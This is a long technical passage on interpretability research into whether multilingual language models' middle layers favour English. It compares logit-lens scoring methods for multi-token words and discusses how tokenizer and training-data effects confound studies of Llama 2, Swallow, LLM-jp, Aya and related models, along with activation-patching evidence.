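In an invented example, a model is translating "musique" into Japanese, and the lens at some middle layer gives a probability of 0.3 to the single token "music" and 0.2 to 音. After the researcher adds 音 to the prompt, the lens gives 0.9 to 楽 at the same layer. The Japanese word 音楽 therefore scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is lower than the English word's 0.3.

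A hidden state at layer i depends only on the layers up to i, so those layers and the unembedding step form a smaller language model. The product of the token probabilities is the probability that this smaller model would write exactly those tokens in that order. The full model does not use this probability.

However, the score covers only one way of splitting the word. In the lens plot for "préparation", Llama 2's middle layers favoured "prepar" with a leading space. A product that starts with the token without the space would leave out that probability.

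### Longer words and smaller products

Every factor below 1 makes the product smaller. If each factor is 0.9, a two-token word scores 0.81 and a six-token word scores 0.53. Llama 2 splits a two-character word into six byte tokens if neither character has its own token. LLM-jp-3 encodes some such words, including 準備 ("preparation"), as one token.

Real models favour unsplit strings even in their final outputs, though a perfect model would not. Lesci and colleagues measured this tokenisation bias. It is probably larger in the smaller model that ends at layer i, because nobody trained that model to predict the next token from that layer.

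This matters most when comparing models. The first version of the study by Zhong and colleagues compared Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Their vocabularies have 32,000, 43,176 and 96,867 tokens, respectively. Llama 2 therefore tends to split a Japanese word into more tokens than LLM-jp does. The word's score in Llama 2 is then a product of more probabilities, which would make it lower even if the two models represented the word equally well.

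Comparisons within one model are safer. LLM-jp's middle layers gave considerably more probability to the Japanese words than to the English ones when the model generated Chinese, but less when it generated French. Both tests used the same 166 sets of words, split into the same tokens, so word length can't explain the reversal.

Shared first characters could explain some of the Japanese lead, and shared first letters could explain some of the English lead. For example, "principle" and the French "principe" begin with the same seven letters, so when the model is about to write the French word, it may also raise the first factor in the English word's score.

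### What the later factors measure

Adding the correct token to the prompt also gives the model information about the answer. Before 音 appears, the hidden state has to carry both the idea of music and the choice of Japanese over English. Once 音 is in the input, it rules out the English word "music" and leaves fairly few possible words, most of them about sound. A high probability for 楽 may then show only that the model has learned to complete a common word.

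In the worked example, the first factor therefore contains nearly all the evidence about English and Japanese. The 0.9 for 楽 mostly measures spelling completion and would probably be high even in a model whose middle layers had no tendency towards Japanese.

Researchers could test this by adding 音 to the end of a prompt whose answer is "snow" and measuring the probability that 楽 comes next. If it were still near 0.9, the second factor would carry no information about the concept in the original prompt. If it fell to 0.3, some of the original probability would come from the original prompt.

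The second factor is still needed to separate Japanese from Chinese, because the shared 音 cancels out of that comparison.

### Product, average and first factor

One way to offset the effect of length is to take the geometric mean of the factors, which is the nth root of the product:

G_i(word) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This gives an average probability per token. In the worked example, the Japanese word's average is √0.18, or about 0.42, which is now higher than the English word's 0.3. The table compares two more invented cases with the same English reading of 0.3.

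| p₁ for 音 | p₂ for 楽 | First factor | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 (English leads) | 0.18 (English leads) | 0.42 (Japanese leads) |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 (Japanese leads) | 0.24 (English leads) | 0.49 (Japanese leads) |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 (Japanese leads) | 0.04 (English leads) | 0.20 (English leads) |

The last row could occur when the model is about to write the Chinese 音乐. The first factor then counts probability toward Japanese that belongs to Chinese, and multiplying by the second factor removes most of it. In the middle row, the product may be too low, since the 0.6 for the second character could reflect a poor lens reading more than uncertainty about the word.

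The geometric mean has a clear advantage when the lens gives every token the same probability, as it nearly does in Llama 2's early layers. Every word then scores 1/V regardless of its length, whereas the product would score a two-token word 32,000 times lower than a one-token word.

But the geometric mean gives high scores to words whose later tokens are easy to guess. Take a five-token word whose first token has a probability of only 0.01 and whose other four have 0.99 each. The product is just under 0.01, but the geometric mean is 0.39, higher than the English word's 0.3. Later tokens are often this easy to guess because the model is given the correct earlier ones. The geometric mean is also not a probability, since the scores of all possible words can add up to far more than one.

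For a comparison between English and Japanese, the first factor, which is the probability of the word's first token, is probably the best single guide, provided that no other candidate word shares that token. The product measures how likely the layer would be to write the complete word. Researchers can report both without extra computation, because calculating the product already requires the first factor. A lead that appears only in the geometric mean is weak evidence, since easily predicted word endings can produce it.

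### Where the word ends

Even the full product can include the probability of longer words. In many vocabularies, a leading space marks the beginning of a word, but nothing marks the end. Pimentel and Meister (2024) point out in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that the product of a word's token probabilities is therefore the probability of all text that starts with those tokens. The score for "music" may include "musical" and "musician".

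The problem also affects the next word. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) gives the example "I was a mat in". After "mat", the model gives a high probability to "ron", which would complete "matron". The product therefore gives "mat" too much probability, and "in" gets too little because some of the probability at that position goes to "ron". The study proves that word probabilities calculated this way can fail to add up to one.

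Pimentel and Meister correct the product with a ratio. If B is the set of tokens that begin a new word, then

P(w) = p₁ × … × pₙ × Σ_{s∈B} P(s | text, w) / Σ_{s∈B} P(s | text)

The numerator is the probability that a new word begins after w, meaning that w has ended. The denominator is the probability that a new word begins where w does. When Pimentel and Meister recalculated the results of two earlier studies of human language with this correction, the measured values changed significantly but the conclusions did not.

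Their method needs text that can be divided into words before the tokenizer runs, so it doesn't transfer directly to Chinese or Japanese. The translation prompts allow a simpler solution. Each answer ends with a quotation mark, so a researcher can multiply the word's probability by the probability that the mark comes next. For the prompt whose answer is 座 ("seat"), this would separate 座 from the longer 座位. But a middle layer may not predict punctuation well, so the extra factor could make all scores less reliable.

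### Reading a layer's top token at every step

Researchers can also let the model write its answer and record what a middle layer ranks first at each step. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* to find out why models often fail at translating into languages with little training text. They suspected that the middle layers find the right concept but the last few layers fail to put it into the target language.

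The dataset started with 400 English words, 100 each of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Google Translate supplied translations and synonyms in 35 other languages. Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B then translated the words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 target languages, giving 108 language pairs.

At each step, the researchers applied the lens to the last ten layers and took each layer's top token. They then added the final layer's top token to the text, as in ordinary generation. They joined each layer's top tokens across steps to get that layer's answer. A middle-layer answer counted as correct if it matched a listed word for the concept in any language except the source language.

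In Aya, 92.6% of the correct final translations had appeared earlier in another language, and in Llama 91.6% had. English was the most common language in both models, making up 30.7% of all correct answers in Aya and 48.5% in Llama in the layers up to the fourth from last. Most of the remaining answers were in other languages with a lot of training text, and the mix was similar for different target languages.

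These shares count top tokens, whereas Trinley and colleagues added up probabilities in the same Aya model. If a layer gives an English word a probability of 0.40 and a Spanish word 0.35, Bafna and colleagues record an English answer and nothing for Spanish. The 30.7% is therefore the share of correct answers that are in English, not the average probability of English.

### Two layers in one answer

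Only the final layer's tokens are added to the text, so a middle layer never continues from its own output. Suppose the middle layer first returns "flow", the start of "flower", while the final layer writes the first piece of a Marathi word. The next step continues from the Marathi text, so the middle layer is unlikely to return "er". The middle layer's combined output then doesn't match "flower", even though it started the right English word.

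This favours languages whose words are single tokens, because a single-token answer is complete after one step. English has more such words than other languages in both model families. Some English words are penalised too, but the penalty is probably greater for Tamil or Ukrainian, so the method may overstate the share of English.

In one published example, a model translated the Hindi word for "animal" into Turkish, and the answer from its fifth-last layer was 동물lar, which combines the Korean word for "animal" with a Turkish plural ending. The final layer had probably already produced "hayvan", the Turkish word for "animal", when the fifth-last layer produced the ending. Bafna and colleagues list this answer as correct Korean, although their stated rule requires an exact match.

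The layer read out one language at one position and another at the next. A strict match would miss the Korean answer, while a looser match would count it but ignore the Turkish piece, so neither captures the mix. *LinguaMap* also joins a middle layer's top tokens into words before identifying their language, so its word-level scores could include similar mixed-language words.

The mixing is easier to see in whole sentences. When a model translated a French remark about being nervous into Chinese, the answer from layer 27 of 32 contained the English words "mean", "already" and "nervous", the Indonesian word "cukup" ("enough") and several Chinese characters. Some words in these middle-layer sentences appear twice. Each token is a separate prediction of what follows the Chinese text written so far, so the mixture doesn't show that layer 27 composes sentences in three languages.

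Other choices in the study also affect the shares:

- The lists contain 7.5 accepted words per concept in English and 12.9 in Russian, but only one in Chinese. A good Chinese synonym would count as wrong and drop out of the total, which raises the share of English.
- The instructions were always in English, even for a translation from Hindi into Turkish. Wendler and colleagues left English out of their main translation prompts for this reason. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt language may matter.
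- The limit at the fourth-last layer is approximate. Including later layers would add more answers in the target language and lower the share of English.

A researcher could avoid the mixing by adding the middle layer's own token to the text at each step, so that the layer could finish "flower" after returning "flow". But an early English token would also make later English tokens more likely, so if English were only slightly more probable at the first position, the result could still be a whole English phrase.

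Bayazit and colleagues generate short continuations from middle layers. In one version they always take the top token, and in another they draw five samples from the most probable tokens that together cover 90% of the probability. A language classifier then identifies the language of each continuation. They suggest that English scored higher here than in their first-token test because English words remain available when the answer isn't restricted to known translations. Another possible cause is that an English first token makes the following tokens more likely to be English. They could check this by classifying only the first word of each continuation.

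### English in open-ended sentences

Tests with one correct answer may represent ordinary writing poorly, even if the scoring is sound. Schut and colleagues therefore had four models continue open-ended sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They wrote ten prompts for each of 72 target words. The English version of one prompt for "bus" is "She took a", which could also continue with "walk".

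In one French example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a sentence about a boat with words for water, a lake and the sun. The lens returned "water", "lake" and "sun" in the layers before the French nouns appeared, but it didn't return English equivalents for "du" ("of the") and "le" ("the"). In a Dutch example, the lens returned "growing" several tokens before the Dutch verb for "grow" appeared, which suggests the model had prepared the word in advance.

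These examples fit the difference between content words and function words in the full results. On average across the four languages, Schut and colleagues found an English equivalent for 55% of the words Llama wrote and 68% of the words Mixtral-8x22B wrote.

They give two explanations for why single-word tests lead to different conclusions. First, a single-word test has one correct token, so most of the probability should end up on it, whereas open-ended writing allows several continuations and the model has to choose both what to say and how to say it. Second, earlier tests used mostly nouns, so they could not show that prepositions and articles behave differently.

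Wendler and colleagues concluded that the middle layers hold concepts that lie closer to English words but belong to no language. Schut and colleagues disagree about content words, which they think the models choose in a space centred on English. They accept that both studies may be right about different things, since a model can represent a concept in several ways and use only one of them when it writes.

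The objection to single-word tests is reasonable, but the new measurement has its own weaknesses. GPT-4o was given each word and a list of the English words and fragments found in the layers, and it rated the best match from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or more counted as English. In the instructions, "how" gets a 4 as a match for the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). Schut and colleagues checked 100 ratings by hand, but a correct rating doesn't show that the English word had much influence on the sentence, or that it was more probable than its competitors.

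Longer words may also have more chances to match. If the list includes readings from every token of a split word, a three-token noun provides three times as many readings as a one-token preposition. Content words are usually longer than function words, so this could explain some of the difference between them. Comparing only single-token nouns and prepositions would remove the problem.

Schut and colleagues also searched only for English equivalents. Without the same search for German words in French sentences, the 55% figure can't show that English has a special role. This comparison matters because Bafna and colleagues found that more than half of the correct middle-layer answers were in languages other than English. They tested single-word translation, though, so the mix might differ in open-ended text.

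### Adding up every way to spell a word

The product method depends on one sequence of tokens, but a model can spell the same word in several ways. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, show how to calculate the probability of the characters themselves. They add up the probabilities of all token sequences that begin with the desired string:

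P(string) = Σ_{T ∈ C(string)} P(T)

C(string) is the set of token sequences that spell the string, where only the last token may run past the string's end. For "flower", it includes the single tokens "flower" and "flowers", as well as "flow" followed by "er". Each sequence's probability is a product like the one Zhong and colleagues calculate, but summing over all the sequences removes the need to choose one.

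The difference can be large when a string ends in the middle of a token. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" so that the last two tokens are "wor" and "l". A score based on that split would leave out about 98% of the string's probability, which belongs to a sequence that ends in the single token "world".

The number of possible token sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the string, so Vieira and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most probable ones. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) instead excludes sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. If the vocabulary contains "cat", for example, the tokenizer never splits that word into "c" and "at", so that split never appears in training. A trained model gives such sequences very little probability, which the method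 treats as zero.

Excluding impossible sequences makes the calculation practical. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the computation each method needs on texts that take the model 23.51 tokens of computation on average. Their method, which also excludes impossible sequences, needed 24.24 tokens, while adding up the full set would have needed about 2 × 10³⁰. They list their method as working with byte-level tokenizers, and Phan and colleagues' method as working with SentencePiece tokenizers, like Llama 2's.

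Counting all the token sequences that spell a text often makes little difference to a model's final outputs. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated that it changes the text's log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though the gap was larger for texts with long, complex words. These results come from the final layer, which the models were trained to predict from, so they don't show how large the gap would be in the middle layers.

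To apply the sum at a middle layer, a researcher would run the model on each sequence, read every factor at layer i and add up the products. The computation would be manageable, because a single run provides the hidden states for all layers. The assumption about impossible sequences is harder to justify. Hayase and colleagues found that OLMo2-1B's final layer gave "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005 after "Hello wor", because "world" was never split there in training. A middle layer may not have learned to give such splits a low probability.

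The researcher would therefore have to measure how much probability each layer gives to sequences the tokenizer would never produce. If that probability were small, the faster methods would work. If the lens often returned fragments such as "fl" where the tokenizer would write "flow", those methods would discard a real part of the English reading, and the slower search over all sequences would be safer. The readings could still be poorly calibrated, as *The Latin Substrate* notes about the lens in general, and summing them would not correct that.

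The sum also leaves much of the vocabulary's influence in place. If a layer gave every token the same probability, a word made of two single-character tokens would still score far below a word with its own token, because a model cut off at that layer would generate the two-token word less often.

The sum also doesn't separate the choice of a language from the spelling of a word. For 音楽, the most probable sequence might still begin with 音, and the probability of 楽 would still come from a position where 音 is already in the input. An exact byte-level score would show how likely a layer is to produce the Japanese word, but a researcher would still need the first position to find out whether the layer favoured Japanese before any of the word was in the input.

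## Separating the tokenizer's effect from the training data's

A model trained mostly on English text usually has a mostly English vocabulary too, because developers tend to build the vocabulary from text similar to the training data. When the logit lens decodes English words from such a model's middle layers, either the training data or the vocabulary could be the cause, and better scoring cannot show which.

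A model trained on far more English than Chinese may represent a concept with a vector that lies closest to the English word. The tokenizer could affect the measurement, because the logit lens can show a whole English word but only a piece of a split Estonian one. It could also affect the model's hidden states, because the way it splits text affects what the model learns during training. In that case, no correction to the readout would remove the effect.

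### Languages within Llama 2

Llama 2's vocabulary and training text both cover some languages much better than others. Comparing languages within the model can show whether the logit-lens readout follows the imbalance in the vocabulary or the one in the training text.

In the Chinese translation and cloze tasks, English leads in the middle layers even though every Chinese word that Wendler and colleagues tested is a single token, so missing Chinese tokens cannot explain that lead. The training text could, since it contained about 690 times as much English as Chinese. The vocabulary may still have had an effect during training, because Llama 2 splits many other Chinese words into characters or bytes and may have learned the language less well as a result.

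The repetition task seems to point the other way. Wendler and colleagues tentatively attribute the weak English phase for Chinese words to each word being a single token. The amount of training text doesn't explain the contrast with German, because Llama 2 saw slightly more German than Chinese. Wendler and colleagues then write more firmly that tokenisation "forces latents through an English-biased semantic space".

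Their Estonian results do not fit this explanation. If single-token words let the model bypass English, Estonian should have the clearest English phase, because almost all of its test words are split. Instead, on the repetition task, the English phase is weakest for Chinese, which has the most single-token words, and Estonian, which has the fewest. It is clearer for the three languages in between.

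First-token matching may have raised the Estonian curve, but 87% of the Russian words are also split, and English still came first there.

Another possible explanation is that a model can copy a word without knowing what it means. Körner and colleagues trained a model on nine languages. After 9.5 billion training tokens, it repeated words with 94.1% accuracy but could not yet translate any word pair that shared no tokens. Copying also seems to depend on very early layers. Doubling certain attention weights in the first three layers of the final model made it copy almost three times as often.

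If Llama 2 has learned an Estonian word poorly, its middle layers may hardly represent the meaning. The English word would then get little probability, leaving the copied fragment more probable. A German word that the model has learned well would also raise the probability of its English equivalent. This would not explain the Chinese result, because Llama 2 has learned the Chinese test words well enough to translate into them. Chinese and Estonian may therefore give similar results for different reasons. Wendler and colleagues suggest almost the opposite, that the model may need its concept space even to identify the task as repeating a word.

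The German data would allow a better test within one language. Of the 104 German words, 45 are single tokens and 59 are split into several, but the published curves combine the two groups. If splitting words strengthens the English phase, that phase should be weaker for the single-token words. Those words are probably also more common, so a fair comparison would have to match the two groups in frequency.

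### Three models for Japanese

Giving different models the same words removes the differences between languages from the comparison. Zhong and colleagues compared Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp this way in 2024. Swallow's developers trained Llama 2 on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese and 10% English. LLM-jp's developers trained their model from scratch on equal amounts of the two languages.

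Swallow's totals in the table include Llama 2's original training as well as Swallow's additional training. The token counts are only roughly comparable, because the three tokenizers split text differently.

| Model | Vocabulary | English tokens seen | Japanese tokens seen | Middle layers on Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 1,794 billion | 2 billion | English |
| Swallow | 43,176 | 1,804 billion | 92 billion | English and Japanese |
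| LLM-jp | 96,867 | 150 billion | 150 billion | mostly Japanese |

English almost disappeared from LLM-jp's middle layers on the Japanese repetition and cloze tasks. The models also differed on French and Chinese tasks. Llama 2 gave the Japanese words almost no probability, while Swallow gave them a noticeable amount, though less than the English words. LLM-jp favoured Japanese for Chinese answers and English for French ones.

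Surprisingly, the logit lens shows Japanese in Swallow's middle layers, even though only about 4% of all its training text was Japanese and about 86% was English. The most recent training may have more influence than the overall share, or the Japanese tokens its developers added may have made Japanese easier for the lens to show.

This comparison cannot separate the tokenizer's effect from the training data's, because the vocabulary and the share of Japanese text both increase from Llama 2 to LLM-jp. According to *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, Swallow has the same architecture as Llama 2, so those two models differ mainly in vocabulary and further training. Because both changed at once, comparing Swallow with Llama 2 cannot separate the effects either.

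Let R(D, T) be the English reading of a model with training text D and tokenizer T. Llama 2 has text D₀ and tokenizer T₀, and Swallow has D₁ and T₁. The difference between them has two parts:

R(D₁, T₁) − R(D₀, T₀) = [R(D₁, T₀) − R(D₀, T₀)] + [R(D₁, T₁) − R(D₁, T₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the extra text, and the second is the effect of the new vocabulary. Both contain R(D₁, T₀), the reading from a model trained on Swallow's text with Llama 2's vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues had no such model, so they could measure only the sum of the two effects.

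Differences between prompts within one model are easier to interpret because the vocabulary stays the same. When Swallow translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable with French as the target than with Chinese. LLM-jp showed the opposite pattern, which is also what the similarity between Japanese and Chinese would suggest. The lens scored the same Japanese words in both cases, so the difference in Swallow must come from the hidden states. Zhong and colleagues suspect that Swallow's training text included French–Chinese word pairs, but they could not check this.

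### Chinese, French and Arabic models

In 2025, Zhong and colleagues extended the comparison to models for three more languages. For the models built on Llama 2 or Mistral, the percentages below cover only the additional training.

| Model | Starting point | English | Specialised language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 13B | Llama 2 | 0% | 100% Chinese |
| Claire-Mistral 7B | Mistral | 0% | 100% French |
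| SambaLingo-Arabic 7B | Llama 2 | 25% | 75% Arabic |
| LLM-jp-3 13B | from scratch | 45.8% | 48.6% Japanese |
| Baichuan2 13B | from scratch | not disclosed | not disclosed (Chinese) |
| Lucie 7B | from scratch | 33.3% | 32.1% French |
| Jais 6.7B | from scratch | 59.0% | 29.4% Arabic |

Each model answered cloze questions in its specialised language. In the models built on Llama 2 or Mistral, that language appeared in the early layers, but most of them still relied mainly on English. The models trained from scratch relied mainly on their specialised language and used little English, apart from Lucie, whose English measurement may include French words.

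Jais is the most informative of these models about the effect of training text. It was trained on twice as much English as Arabic, yet its middle layers favoured Arabic on Arabic questions. English can therefore be the largest language in the training text without dominating the readout. Any errors in GPT-4's Arabic translations would have biased the measurement against Arabic. A vocabulary with many Arabic tokens could have biased it towards Arabic, but the study does not report vocabulary sizes for these models.

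Claire-Mistral could show the effect of training text alone if its developers kept Mistral's vocabulary. After additional training only on French, the model's French probability stayed low in the middle layers on every translation task. If the vocabulary was unchanged, this would suggest new text changes the readout slowly when the vocabulary stays the same. It could also mean the additional training was too short, and Zhong and colleagues warn that their word list is poorly suited to French.

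They also asked questions whose answers depend on the country. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama 2 answered 英語, the Japanese word for English. Swallow and LLM-jp-3 gave the Japanese word for Japanese, and it appeared in earlier layers. Missing tokens probably don't explain Llama 2's mistake, since it wrote the wrong answer in Japanese. The example suggests that English training text affects which facts the model retrieves, as well as which words the lens shows. But it is weak evidence about the middle layers, because the full test had only 49 questions and compared answers that differed in both content and language.

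### Aya-23 and Llama 3.1

Cohere trained Aya-23-8B on a more balanced mix of 23 languages. Trinley and colleagues compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text was only about 8% multilingual, and with Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B. The models translated single words in 54 tasks covering 13 languages, with five examples in each prompt. For each language, the researchers measured the area under its probability curve across the layers, which reflects both how high the curve rises and how many layers it stays high for.

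Aya differed significantly from Llama 3.1 in eight of the 13 languages. When Aya translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese. In Llama 3.1, English dominated until the final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese led through most of the layers, even though the question was in English.

English still had the highest probability in Aya. Aya and Llama 3.1 differ in eight languages, and English is not one of the seven that the study names. Balanced training may therefore have added other languages to the middle layers without making English much weaker. Bafna and colleagues found a smaller share of English in Aya than in Llama 3.1, but they counted correct top-ranked answers, so the two results need not conflict.

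These models also differ in vocabulary. For all four non-English languages, more words on Schut and colleagues' list are single tokens in the larger version of Aya-23 than in the larger version of Llama 3.1. Chinese-LLaMA-2 has 20,000 tokens that Llama 2 lacks. In both pairs, as with the Japanese models, the model trained on more non-English text also has more tokens for it. Cohere has not published Aya's training text, so researchers cannot calculate how much more of each language it was trained on.

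Trinley and colleagues also found that the readings depended on the task. Across the models, being the target language significantly changed the readings for 12 of the 13 languages, and being the source language did so for seven. The vocabulary stays the same from task to task, so it cannot cause these shifts by itself. An experiment's choice of target languages can therefore change how multilingual a model appears.

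### Changing the text but not the vocabulary

A cleaner test is to train several models with the same tokenizer on different text. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each. All had the same tokenizer, architecture and source of English text, but some also learned one of eight other languages. The researchers made four comparisons for each language to account for differences in the amount of English, the total amount of training and the English documents the models shared.

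The models represented English concepts differently if they had also learned a second language. In all 32 comparisons, this difference was larger than that between two English-only models with different random starting values. It was also larger in the hidden states than in the token embeddings, and it peaked in the middle layers. Training text alone can therefore change representations in the layers where latent-language studies find English. But the experiment measured the positions of English concepts, so it does not show whether more English text would make the lens return more English for a Chinese prompt.

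*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the share of English in the training text, up to 90%. The study broke the models' computation into features, which are patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning, and measured how many languages each feature responded to. Features in the early and late layers were more language-specific, while those in the middle responded to many languages. This pattern held across the mixtures. The share of English therefore does not seem to determine whether the middle layers are shared between languages, though it could still determine which language's words lie closest to the shared representation.

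*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* includes a logit-lens analysis that may also isolate the training data's effect. Qwen 3 shifted toward English in earlier layers than the two Japanese models built from it. If those models kept Qwen 3's vocabulary, the additional Japanese training must have delayed the shift. The analysis used at most 50 prompts per task, and the paper treats the lens as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

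### Changing the vocabulary but not the text

The reverse experiment, which keeps the text and changes the tokenizer, provides some evidence that the tokenizer affects what a model learns. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) describes experiments by Kallini and colleagues, who varied how many tokens two languages shared in bilingual models. Models with any shared tokens did better on language tasks than models with none, even when the shared tokens were false friends, which look alike but differ in meaning. The vocabulary can thus affect both how well a model transfers knowledge between languages and what the lens can display.

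*Large Vocabulary Size Improves Large Language Models* (2024) comes close to supplying the model missing from the Swallow comparison. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. One version kept the original vocabulary, and others used a new Japanese vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. With Llama 2 itself, these models provide every term in the equation above: the original model, the original vocabulary with new text, and a new vocabulary with new text.

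The versions with the new vocabulary did better on Japanese commonsense questions, even though their token vectors had to start at least partly from random values. The published results are test scores, so they do not show whether the middle layers changed. A logit-lens reading could also mislead, because a vocabulary built for Japanese may lack tokens for many English words, and English could disappear from the readout for that reason alone.

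The 14 models of *TokSuite* offer the widest choice of vocabularies. Altıntaş and colleagues trained them on the same documents in the same order. They also combined the vocabularies into one list, so that a token shared by several models starts from the same vector in each. The vocabularies range from 259 tokens, mostly single bytes, to more than 256,000. Excluding the byte vocabulary, the share of Chinese words that take two or more tokens ranges from 13% to 97%, compared with 10% to 56% for English.

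The amount of training text differed between models, because each trained on about 100 billion tokens and some tokenizers fit more text into a token. The model with GPT-2's tokenizer trained on 264 gigabytes of text, while the one with the tokenizer of XGLM, an earlier multilingual model from Meta, trained on 477. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained four more models on equal amounts of text. Their main results on how well models cope with altered text stayed the same, but a latent-language study would have to check whether its own measurements do too.

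They tested the models' answers, not their middle layers, and nobody seems to have published a logit-lens study of these models. One could start by comparing the model that uses GPT-2's English-only vocabulary with the one that uses Qwen 3's multilingual vocabulary. If the model with GPT-2's vocabulary gave English much more probability on the same Chinese prompts, the vocabulary would be a likely cause. The result would combine the vocabulary's effect on the hidden states with its effect on the readout. The tokenizers also differ in how they treat spaces and numbers, so comparing a single pair would not be enough.

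A null result would be harder to interpret. The models' training text was far more balanced across languages than Llama 2's, so even if English led in none of the 14 models, the vocabulary might still strengthen an English lead in a model trained on much more English text. The models are also small and did little better than chance on the harder multilingual tests, so they might fail at translation prompts, though most of them could answer simple questions such as what the capital of France is.

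### One vocabulary over the course of training

Körner and colleagues followed one model through training. Its tokenizer never changed, so any change between two checkpoints must have come from what the model learned. Half of the training text was English, and each of the other eight languages made up 6.25%.

The source and target words are identical in 4.4% of the translation pairs, share some tokens in 18.5%, and share none in 77.1%. The last group includes every pair of a Chinese or Japanese word with a word in Latin letters. The model learned to translate pairs with shared tokens first, but it later learned some of the others too, so a link between two languages can form without any tokens in common.

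To find out when the middle layers became useful for translation, the researchers combined the bottom and top layers of the final model with middle layers from earlier checkpoints. With middle layers from about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's translation accuracy. The middle layers had thus learned most of what they needed well before the complete model could use it.

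The model also became much better at translating into English than out of it, and this difference emerged around the point where it began to translate words with no shared tokens. The amount of English in the training text could have caused this, but so could the translations it contained. The researchers found more sentences with matching translations in language pairs that included English. The rate was 1.61% for English and Spanish, compared with 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian.

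This does not rule out the vocabulary as a cause, because the tokenizer, though the same at every checkpoint, may have made English words easier to learn from the start. Accuracy also improved more for translation into Chinese and Japanese than out of them, although each language made up only 6.25% of the text. The amount of text therefore cannot be the only reason one direction improved more than the other. The researchers suggest that the distinctive scripts of these languages may help.

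Translation accuracy also differs from a latent-language reading. Körner and colleagues applied the lens mainly to compare copying with translation, and they combined the results for all 72 translation directions. They note that their scores depend on word length and script. Because they saved the model 200 times during training, another study could measure the English reading at each checkpoint. If that reading grew while the vocabulary stayed the same, learning would have to be part of the cause. Measuring how much the vocabulary contributes to that growth would require repeating the training with a different tokenizer.

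## Checks that do not depend on matching translated words

Researchers can also study a model's middle layers without comparing the lens probabilities of an English word and its translation. They can copy a hidden state from one prompt into another and see what the model writes, measure the hidden state's direction, add up the probabilities of all tokens in each script, or train their own lens. These methods avoid some of the token effects, but most still depend on the vocabulary at some point.

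### Copying a hidden state into another prompt

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and lets the remaining layers finish the second run. If the answer changes, the copied hidden state contained information that those layers use. The logit lens cannot show this, because a word can score highly in a middle layer without affecting the output.

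Dumas and colleagues applied the method to word translation in Llama 2 7B. In their example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the hidden state at the end of the source prompt into the same place in the target prompt, one layer at a time. The table shows which kind of answer was most probable over 200 pairs of prompts.

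| Layer of the copied hidden state | Answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | target prompt | source prompt |
| 16–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | source prompt | source prompt |

Up to layer 11, the copied hidden state makes no difference, so it probably contains nothing specific to the translation yet. Copying from a prompt with random words in random languages does no harm in those layers either. From about layer 12 the hidden state contains the output language, and from about layer 16 it also contains the concept.

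The logit lens shows English only from around the middle of the same model, by which point the hidden state already contains the instruction to answer in Chinese. The English words therefore do not show that the output language is still undetermined. The model could still be going through English to reach its Chinese answer.

The order was less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The stage that produces answers like "limone" was weaker in these models, which suggests that they determine the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

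### A concept averaged over languages

The layer ranges leave open whether the model represents a concept separately from its language. Suppose it does, and the hidden state for concept C in language ℓ is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

z(C, ℓ) = z_C + z_ℓ

The average over k languages is then

(1/k) Σ_i z(C, ℓ_i) = z_C + (1/k) Σ_i z_ℓi

Averaging preserves the concept part and mixes only the language parts. If the model instead had a separate representation of "book" for each language, the average would be a mixture that later layers might not be able to use.

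To test this, Dumas and colleagues used five prompts that translated the same concept between different languages. The source words were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the answers were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They averaged the five prompts' hidden states at the last token of the word to be translated and copied the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt, from a chosen layer up to the last.

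With any starting layer from 0 to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for the source concept a high probability. Averaging hidden states over prompts with different language pairs worked better than using a hidden state from a single prompt. Averaging over five prompts with the same language pair did not help in this way, so the improvement came from combining languages. All the other models tested this way, including Llama 2 70B and Aya-23-8B, also showed the improvement.

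Dumas and colleagues still scored the answers by their possible first tokens, using sets with no tokens in common. But they read those tokens at the final layer, where the model makes its predictions, so a bias of the lens in the middle layers cannot affect the result.

Another of their experiments does not use first tokens. They copied averaged concepts into a prompt that asks for a definition and let the model write one. A separate language model then rated how close the text was in meaning to dictionary definitions. These definitions scored about as well as those the model wrote when prompted with the word itself, or better.

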